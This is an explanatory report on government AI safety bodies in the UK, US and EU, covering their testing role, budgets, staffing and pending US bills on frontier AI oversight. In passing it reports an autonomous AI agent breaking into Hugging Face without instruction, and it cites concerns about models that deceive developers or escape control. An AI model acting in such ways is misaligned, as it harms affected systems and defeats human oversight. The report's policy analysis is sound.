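# AI safety experts in government and international oversight of frontier AI

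## What government AI safety bodies do and where they stand

Government AI safety bodies are public offices whose staff study and test the most capable AI models, which a small number of private companies build. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen can either trust the company's account or employ people who can check it. The United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and several other governments have started employing such people since 2023. The offices are mostly small, and their powers differ considerably. British and American testers rely on developers agreeing to give them access to a model, while their EU counterparts have been able to require access since August 2026.

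Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. These systems include agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, running code and using websites. General-purpose models are hard to oversee because the skill that lets them repair a hospital's software also lets them find security flaws in it. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, called it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

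### Testing, setting standards and regulating

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The testers choose a danger, break it into tasks they can score, give the model those tasks along with whatever tools a real attacker would have, and compare the result with earlier models or human experts. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run cyberattack tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which stay on the company's own servers. Recent open models from China did about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This gap can help ministers make a rough estimate of how long a dangerous skill stays behind a company's safeguards before anyone can get it for free.

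Pre-deployment testing usually means an evaluation that an outside body runs before a company releases a model. The timing matters because the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back before release, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Companies publish some of the findings in the technical documents they issue with new models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

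Besides testing, a government can set standards and regulate. Setting standards means writing down how to measure something or what counts as adequate security, and leaving companies to adopt the result. Regulating means applying binding rules to companies and punishing those that break them. One US agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, does all three for cars, as the Associated Press pointed out in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It runs cars with dummies in them into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards.

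No US office does the same for AI. The Commerce Department's testing body, called the US center here because it has had three names, evaluates models and helps industry write standards. Companies take part in both voluntarily. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The center also assesses foreign systems, and this summer it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers and the rest of the federal government may ignore the center's conclusions.

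The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Until August 2026 it could only engage with companies informally (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can now demand documents and access to a model, order changes and impose fines. Testing is a smaller part of its work than of UK AISI's. The Office can evaluate a model when the company's documents don't provide enough information, or when a panel of independent scientists raises an alert. The procedure does not include a routine examination before each release.

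Different bodies therefore hold the expertise and the legal power. UK AISI has a large testing staff but cannot compel anyone, while the EU AI Office can compel companies but has far fewer people to examine what they hand over.

### From Bletchley to "super intelligence"

Most of these bodies trace back to the AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration with the EU on the risks of frontier AI. The British government turned a taskforce it had set up earlier that year into the AI Safety Institute, and the US government announced an institute of the same name in the same week. The US institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and does not regulate. Leading AI companies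 voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the US AI Safety Institute.

Japan, Singapore and Canada set up their own institutes in 2024 to do testing and research, with no powers over companies. The European Commission, by contrast, created the EU AI Office to apply the AI Act. According to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), it did so by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the Act entered into force.

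Government AI safety bodies then began to change their names, starting with Britain's. In February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes the new name as reflecting a focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute remained part of government, and its later output shows that it was still interested in frontier models.

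The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The new mission narrowed the center's evaluations to "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Staff were also to look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last task made the center, at least on paper, partly an advocate for the industry whose products it tests.

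It is less clear how much the center's daily work changed. The center kept its voluntary agreements and evaluations under the new mission, and two people familiar with it told Transformer that it still tests frontier models and does research much as it did under President Biden. The new mission probably affects what the center may call a problem and whom it represents abroad more than it affects its engineers' routine work.

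At the end of September 2026, President Trump said that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). Researchers had used that word for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. Some experts find the official term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026). The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its published list of tasks has the same six items as the 2025 list, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI and CAISSI are the same office, and its mission changed only when it became CAISI.

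### Staff and money

Official figures cover only some of what government AI safety bodies do. For UK AISI, the best source is its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. DSIT also described Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, as an international reference point.

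Reported staff numbers at the EU AI Office have risen slowly. The European Commission's *European AI Office* puts the staff at more than 125. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that there were over 140, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July 2026, a Commission official told Soares there were 145. The only budget figure in circulation for the Office comes from a think tank, the Center for Future Generations. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites that figure, €46.5 million, against the £100 million with which UK AISI began. Both look like founding sums that cover more than one year rather than annual budgets.

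| Body | Parent | Staff | Money | Must companies cooperate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US center (CAISSI) | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Under a third of UK AISI's (Transformer) | $10 million a year; about $15 million with a loan | No |
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Over 100 technical staff (DSIT) | Roughly $80–90 million a year, inferred from press comparisons | No |
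| EU AI Office | European Commission | 145, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares) | €46.5 million, probably over several years | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

The smaller institutes have much less money. When Canada's government launched its institute in 2024, it promised C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year.

Only about half of the European AI Office's 145 staff work on safety or compliance. Other units promote AI in robotics, health care and industry at large, because the Office also has to help Europe adopt the technology. The fairest comparison with UK AISI's hundred-odd technical staff is therefore the Office's safety unit of 38, most of whom have technical backgrounds, according to Virkkunen. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts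 across the safety and compliance units during 2027.

People arguing about the US center often cite the gap between its budget and that of UK AISI, but published estimates of the gap differ. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and reports that UK AISI gets almost six times as much.

The difference comes entirely from the American figures. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and Transformer's "almost" six times $15 million is just under $90 million, so both outlets seem to have much the same British budget in mind, between $80 million and $90 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the British budget is between £60 million and £67 million.

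Transformer and the Associated Press give different budget figures for the center because they treat a loan differently. Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the center. The center has also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects, and is spreading the money over two years. Transformer adds half of the loan to this year's appropriation, and the Associated Press leaves it out. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the administration's requested increase of $16.05 million would bring the center's total to $27 million. That puts the present base at about $11 million, near the lower figure.

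The center can spend $15 million this year, but Congress has committed only $10 million or $11 million to it, because the loan runs out. The British institute has six to eight times as much money by either measure, although the companies it tests are mostly American.

Two other things could change the ratio, in opposite directions. The center accounts for only about a fifth of the $56 million that the same committee document gives for AI activities in the NIST budget program containing it. Some of the remainder surely pays for expertise that the government could draw on, though general work on measurement and standards is no substitute for a team that tests frontier models. The British figure is about to rise. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over what period. If spread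 over three years, the sum would add £40 million a year, well over half the institute's apparent present budget.

### What is in dispute

One argument is about how much expertise and authority a government should have at home. Nearly everyone involved accepts that officials need some ability to understand frontier models. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the US center more money and support. People disagree over whether that center should grow to about the size of its British counterpart or larger, whether testers should have legal powers like those in Europe, and whether private auditors or the companies themselves would do the job better.

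Governments also disagree about what they should do together. Their institutes already compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and South Korea. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries have signed on. The EU backs the plan. The US administration regards international regulation as a threat to innovation and does not want binding rules of that kind, and most of the leading developers are American.

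## The case for a larger expert body inside government

People who want a bigger government testing body mostly have the US center in mind. Companies know much more about frontier models than officials do, but officials will have to make decisions about those models, often at short notice. They argue that officials will decide better if the government already employs people who understand the technology. Someone can accept this argument without favouring regulation.

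### What officials cannot see

American government laboratories developed nuclear weapons, and a military research agency produced the early internet, so the government had its own experts from the start. But private companies developed frontier AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, puts the private share of US computing power at almost 94%. It also argues that the companies are badly placed to manage risks to the country, because they lack national security expertise and have little commercial reason to acquire it. For example, an engineer may know that a model answers questions about viruses well but not know which answers a weapons programme would need.

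The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that little of what AI companies know reaches government. Competition keeps much of it secret, what does get out circulates among specialists, and briefings for policymakers are rare, general and sanitized. In a later report, IFP listed things that companies mostly don't have to disclose, such as how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones and how much of their research AI now does. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but as IFP reads them, neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in at Hugging Face, which it disclosed anyway.

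IFP is not a neutral source on the gap because it wants a larger center, but the point about state law is easy to check. Hiring more people would close only part of the gap, because testers learn about a company's internal models and research only if the company agrees to discuss them or the law requires it to.

### Decisions at short notice

IFP's main example of a hurried decision comes from spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned out to be much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks by themselves. Researchers had warned of this for over a year. Within days of the release, the White House formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and other critical systems, still had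 no access to Mythos.

The episode shows that officials were unprepared, but it is weaker evidence that a larger center would have fixed the problem. More engineers at the Commerce Department could have told the Treasury what the models could do, but hiring them would not by itself have given CISA access to Mythos.

Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, give a slower-moving example in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. AI's demand for electricity has become a bottleneck, and they argue that anyone extending the published trends could have predicted this by 2022 at the latest. A small office assigned to extend those trends could have warned the government years earlier to start removing barriers to new power plants.

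These examples support different kinds of office. The electricity forecast needed only an official whose job was to read public research and tell somebody senior, and a handful of good analysts could do that. Judging Mythos before its release would have cost a good deal more, because it would have taken access to the model, people who can attack computer systems, and enough computing power to run the tests.

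A standing team would have plenty to do even if Congress never regulated AI. Officials who set export controls want to know how far behind Chinese developers are. Agencies buying AI need to know whether a foreign model contains a back door. Egan and colleagues add that officials who can see a danger coming can write narrow rules for it, whereas a surprise disaster could cause a public backlash, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did against nuclear power. Nobody has tested this political prediction for AI, but it explains why some people who dislike regulation still want the experts.

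### Paying now to keep options open

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn the case into an argument about timing. They start from four assumptions:

- AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to get the benefits and limit the harm.
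- A technology with such large military uses will end up under some government oversight, whatever anyone would prefer.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for doing this well.

Most of the argument depends on the years a government needs to recruit scarce specialists, set up secure places for testing and draft flexible legal authority. Winter and Bullock think that if a government waits until the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Writing detailed rules today would mean guessing, which they think governments do badly. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made obsolete almost at once. They would therefore build the capacity now and delay most of the rules.

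Expert staff are like a financial option, because the government pays a known sum now to be able to act later and can let that ability lapse if progress in AI stalls. Winter and Bullock would hire more top people than current rules require, so that governments have a reserve when something goes wrong. They think governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort ...", and that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worthwhile, because it has a 5% chance of affecting the most important invention in history.

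A center of the size IFP proposes could be worth funding even if it is very likely to be useless. Suppose it costs $84 million a year and has a 95% chance of being useless. It breaks even if it is worth $1.7 billion in the other 5% of cases ($84 million divided by 0.05), and a single large cyberattack can do more damage than that. This case doesn't need the much stronger claim that almost any chance of a benefit justifies almost any spending, which gives no way to choose between an $84 million center and an $8 billion one.

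The case for a larger expert body also assumes that its only drawback is the expense. Someone could object that regulators with more capacity will look for reasons to use it, and Winter and Bullock take this seriously. They reply that testing, recruitment and whistleblower protection are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can oversee the agencies. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because they think the Pentagon has already misused such powers to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. The reply seems right about testers, who mostly produce information. It is less reassuring about the reporting duties Winter and Bullock also want, which they acknowledge a later government could make more burdensome.

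### IFP's budget for the center

IFP has estimated how much the center's work would cost. It collected the tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Secretary Lutnick's announcement gave the center, sorted them into four groups and estimated the staff each would need. The Action Plan only recommends these tasks, so no law requires the center to do them. IFP then priced two versions of the center, a "limited" one at $26 million a year and an "equipped" one at $84 million. The group costs below are for the equipped version.

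Developing evaluations and standards is the largest group, at $24.6 million. Staff would build tests of whether models help with weapons, contain hidden back doors and resist attack, and would write standards for things like secure government data centers. IFP expects the tests to last for many years before they need major updates, which would let engineers move to other work later. That looks optimistic, because a test no longer distinguishes between models once most of them pass it, and scores can rise quickly. On one benchmark of PhD-level questions, OpenAI's models went from 36% in 2023 to 77% a year later, according to Egan and colleagues.

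Running the tests and following the field would cost $13.7 million. Testing takes a lot of labour. A model's score depends heavily on the tools and instructions around it, so evaluators have to try many set-ups to find out what it can do at its best. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem or failed only because the question was faulty. The same group would work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects.

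Another $10.2 million would pay for sharing findings, representing the United States in international standards bodies and dealing with industry. The smallest group, at $3.5 million, would bring in leading researchers and work with outside research programmes, including those of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

Dividing these four sums by IFP's full cost per employee, $351,360, gives very nearly whole numbers: 70, 39, 29 and 10 people. That makes 148 of the planned 184 staff, leaving 36 for leadership, operations and support. The total is easy to reproduce too. IFP takes $195,200 as the average salary, multiplies it by 1.8 for the full cost of employing someone and adds 10% for overhead. It then adds 10% of the result for contracts and 8% for computing:

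184 × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $83.9 million

At the same cost per head, the limited center's $26 million would pay for 57 people. They could run the core tests on weapons, cyberattacks and Chinese models, and hold two meetings a year on testing methods. They would have little time for intelligence work or for helping industry prepare for incidents.

IFP also says that matching British spending as a share of the total government budget would take $850 million a year, which seems too high. US federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, so the $80–90 million a year that press comparisons imply for UK AISI would scale to about $340 million.

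### The computing budget looks too small

The weakest part of IFP's estimate is the 8% for computing, which comes to $5.7 million a year. AI researchers now do much of their work through AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. The heaviest users use as much as $23,000 worth a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

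Neither IFP nor OpenAI has combined these figures, but their published numbers allow a rough calculation. If only the 119 people in IFP's plan who would do research, build tests or run them each used $2,400 of AI per working day, they would use $285,600 a day, and the $5.7 million would last 20 working days. Over a year of 220 working days, the bill would be about $63 million, eleven times what IFP budgets and nearly as much as the center's $65 million payroll. This would raise the center's annual cost from $84 million to about $141 million.

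The real bill would probably be lower. OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models, and its staff may use them more freely than a government office would. Agents could also do some of the work that IFP wants to hire people for. But to stay within IFP's allowance, the center's researchers could spend only about $217 a day each, 9% of the OpenAI median. Even at a quarter of the median, they would need $16 million. The allowance also has to cover the evaluations themselves, which use computing power whenever a model under test works through a long task. Developers could give the center free use of their models, but it would then depend on the companies it tests to supply its everyday tools.

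So $84 million probably buys a center that is short of computing power. IFP itself now calls the sum a minimum.

### Who would do what

In that later report, IFP emphasizes the center's position in government more than its size. It wants the center to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. Center staff would work inside the AI companies, organize outside evaluators and advise on export controls. The center could also sign contracts to support the companies' own safety research, for example by paying for computing.

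IFP wrote the report after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI, meaning limiting the speed of some frontier development. IFP wants the center to draft guidelines before anyone needs them, setting risk thresholds for AI research done by AI. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider steering people and computing power away from that research and towards safety work and wider use of existing models.

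Other agencies would keep their own fields and draw on the center's expertise. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would handle biological risks, the National Security Agency and CISA would handle cybersecurity, and the Treasury would handle risks to finance. The center would probably work with the Energy Department or Homeland Security to develop tests that need secret weapons knowledge.

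The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes a more expensive design for an enlarged body, "CAISI+", in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from mid-2025 or later. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67–155 million a year, after $155–275 million to set up. Part of the cost is for secure computing. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. FAS therefore wants a site that is disconnected from outside networks and could withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service. The site could be small, with 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its 2024 models. Less sensitive work would go to the Energy Department's laboratories. FAS acknowledges that without a secure site, the center could not safely hold the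 weights and its testing would suffer badly.

FAS would also make the center's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council. The director could place warnings in the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. IFP's proposal for a direct line to a senior official is more modest.

AFPI recommends $50–100 million a year. The center had only 20 to 30 full-time staff when Salvador and colleagues wrote in March 2026. They see it as a "technical strike team" that other agencies can call on. It would also write standards, give industry a point of contact in government and send security leaders a quarterly report on competition with rival countries. They want a second group of experts in the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats to study how adversaries use new technology.

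Their computing plan is far larger than FAS's. They want the Energy Department and the Pentagon to lead construction of classified data centers with computing power equal to at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for the whole government to share. These are mainly meant to let agencies use AI on secret data, though the center could presumably run tests there. Classified computing is scarce now. In 2025 an official at one US military command boasted of acquiring 28 H100s.

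### What Congress has provided

| Proposal or decision | Money per year | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 20–30 in March 2026 (Salvador and colleagues) |
| House bill to put the center into law | $20 million | – |
| IFP, limited | $26 million | About 57, calculated from IFP's cost per head |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | – |
| AFPI | $50–100 million | – |
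| FAS, CAISI+ | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical |
| IFP, equipped | $84 million | 184 |

The administration's request almost exactly matches IFP's limited center. Officials prepared it before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, and the White House has since seemed open to more. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He did not name a figure.

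At the same hearing Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year. His own bill would write the center into law and authorize $20 million, less than the administration asked for. The House Science Committee advanced it in June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). According to FedScoop, the vote was unanimous. Obernolte had offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

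Congress has not done so. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026 under a stopgap law that runs to December 11 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgap laws normally hold agencies near the previous year's rate, which for the center is about $10 million. A full-year bill drafted by senators, which covers the Commerce Department, would give $414.2 million to the bureau that enforces export controls, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That figure gives some idea of what the government pays for AI-related work it considers essential.

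The administration could increase the center's budget without waiting for Congress. IFP points to NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. Raising the center's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible money, which NIST's other laboratories would have to give up.

### Allies with different aims

Groups that often disagree on AI policy support a larger center. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sent House appropriators a letter asking for more money for NIST and the center. The signatories include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, which work on AI safety, as well as the software company Workday and a software industry association (ARI, 2026). The letter does not specify an amount or which of the center's tasks should come first.

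The detailed plans show more of the disagreement. FAS worries about catastrophes, including models that deceive their developers or escape human control, and wants the center to research how to prevent them. AFPI wants the United States to win the AI race, and its center would support American AI exports and oppose foreign rules that hurt American companies, such as the EU's AI Act. IFP is somewhere in between. It argues from national security and American leadership, but its guidelines could lead the government to slow some of the leading companies' research.

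These groups can still agree on much of the center's daily work. All of them want tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and staff who can explain the results to senior officials. FAS and AFPI also want Congress to set the center's duties in law. FAS wants stable funding and a clear mandate on large-scale risks, while AFPI wants to stop a later administration from using the center for diversity programs and wants Congress to ban such work.

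FAS's and AFPI's aims for the center would conflict if it found that an American model gave real help to someone making a pathogen. FAS would have the director warn the President. AFPI also wants the center to look for such dangers, but it would have the same office help American companies sell their AI abroad and bring the companies' complaints to the rest of the government.

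## The case for giving government experts legal powers

A better-funded testing body would know more about frontier models, but companies could still refuse it access, and ministers could still ignore its findings. People who want to give government experts legal powers can point to examples of both from 2026.

In September, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). It depends on the companies' goodwill and had no legal way to get the models sooner.

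In the United States, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The US center, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the models days before they went offline. According to Transformer, the results had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over among themselves.

The government already had a way to stop those models and used it, but it was not required to consult its own testers first. New powers over companies would not have changed that, though a law on how ministers must reach such decisions might have.

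### Four different powers

Calls to give AI oversight "teeth" can mean any of four powers:

- Demanding information makes companies hand over documents, answer questions and report accidents.
- Testing gives officials, or auditors they approve, access to the model itself whether or not the company agrees.
- Requiring changes lets officials order better safeguards or security.
- Stopping a model keeps it off the market, withdraws it or halts its use inside the company.

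A legislature can grant some of these powers without the others. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department before models are released (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A House bill of July 2026 focused on letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

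Mistakes by officials do more harm with some of these powers than with others. An unnecessary request for documents wastes a few weeks of staff time, but an unnecessary stop order could cost a company much of its revenue while its competitors carry on. Officials can't use the stronger powers well without information, because companies run their newest models internally before the public hears of them.

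### The bill that codifies the US center

The bill closest to passing in 2026 contains none of the four powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write the US center's existence and duties into statute, so that a later administration could not abolish it by order. The center would keep testing models under voluntary agreements. Its director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and would decide whether to publish them. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, the most that House appropriators allowed, and denies the director any regulatory or enforcement authority. All of these provisions would expire after five years.

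The version that went to committee would also keep information the center gets from a company secret unless the company agreed to release it, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the company's related activities. This should make companies more willing to share. But if the data showed that a company's model could help someone make a pathogen, a regulator might not be able to use that data to order a fix. If Congress later wanted to require changes, it would have to amend this clause or have the regulator collect the same evidence again.

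The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. It was one of 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader draft House bill in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorize $100 million for the center and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish reports on their models' risks and hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the center (Cybersecurity Dive). They would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Each violation could cost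 $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also reported industry objections to the auditing rules.

The draft would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, which left it with almost no chance of passing. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

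The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a compute threshold. It applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started to. The duties then grow with the developer's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model by the day of release. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred.
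- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. They would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework is good enough.

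A company could pass the yearly audit by faithfully following a lax framework. The verification organization is meant to close this gap. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first. The company would have 14 days to explain what it intended to fix, and the verification organization would then have seven days to say whether that was adequate. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an accident.

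The verifier would have to decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill includes no method for making this comparison, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about how many new medicines justify a small chance of an engineered epidemic. It is also unclear whether a company would have to accept the verifier's recommendations. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, so this would be decided after the law passed.

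The power to stop a model is more precise. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be extended only with a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

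This section would also restrain the government. It would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, which would make it harder to improvise with export controls, as the administration did with Mythos and Fable. If the department had published testing methods, the Secretary would have to apply them in a written assessment before making a final finding. Testers would therefore have a formal role in the procedure. The Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary, but could overrule the advice.

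### Stronger bills in December

By early December, Trahan had revised the bill, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. The July text barred states from adding their own rules on the matters it covered, while the revision would not override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two new proposals. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, companies would need government approval to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use.

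The SAFE draft would also let the US center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs to their development. Hashim and colleagues read this as allowing the center to ban fully automated AI research, which makes the draft the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. They consider it the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

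None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse.

### OpenAI's blueprint

In 2023 OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes weaker oversight. The center would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and equipment to do so. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

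The duty to publish could have some effect, because a company that released a model against the center's advice would have to defend the choice in public. The deadline is the bigger weakness. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement is only as strong as the center's capacity to keep up. If Congress kept the center's budget at about $10 million a year, without the extra money OpenAI wants for it, the law might regularly allow companies to release untested models.

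Khan also questions OpenAI's plan for a new industry of private assessors. With only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent. Anthropic published a stricter proposal eight days after OpenAI's. It is modelled on aviation safety and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

| Law or proposal | Who tests | Can officials require changes? | Can officials stop a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
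| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | EU AI Office, in certain cases | Yes | Yes | Powers in force since 2 August |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | US center, if the company agrees | No | No | Through committee; no floor vote by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private organizations | Depends on rules still to be written | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Since revised |
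| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | By withholding approval | Yes | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Yes | Discussion draft |
| OpenAI's blueprint | US center, once it has the capacity | No | No | Company proposal |

### Would these laws have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

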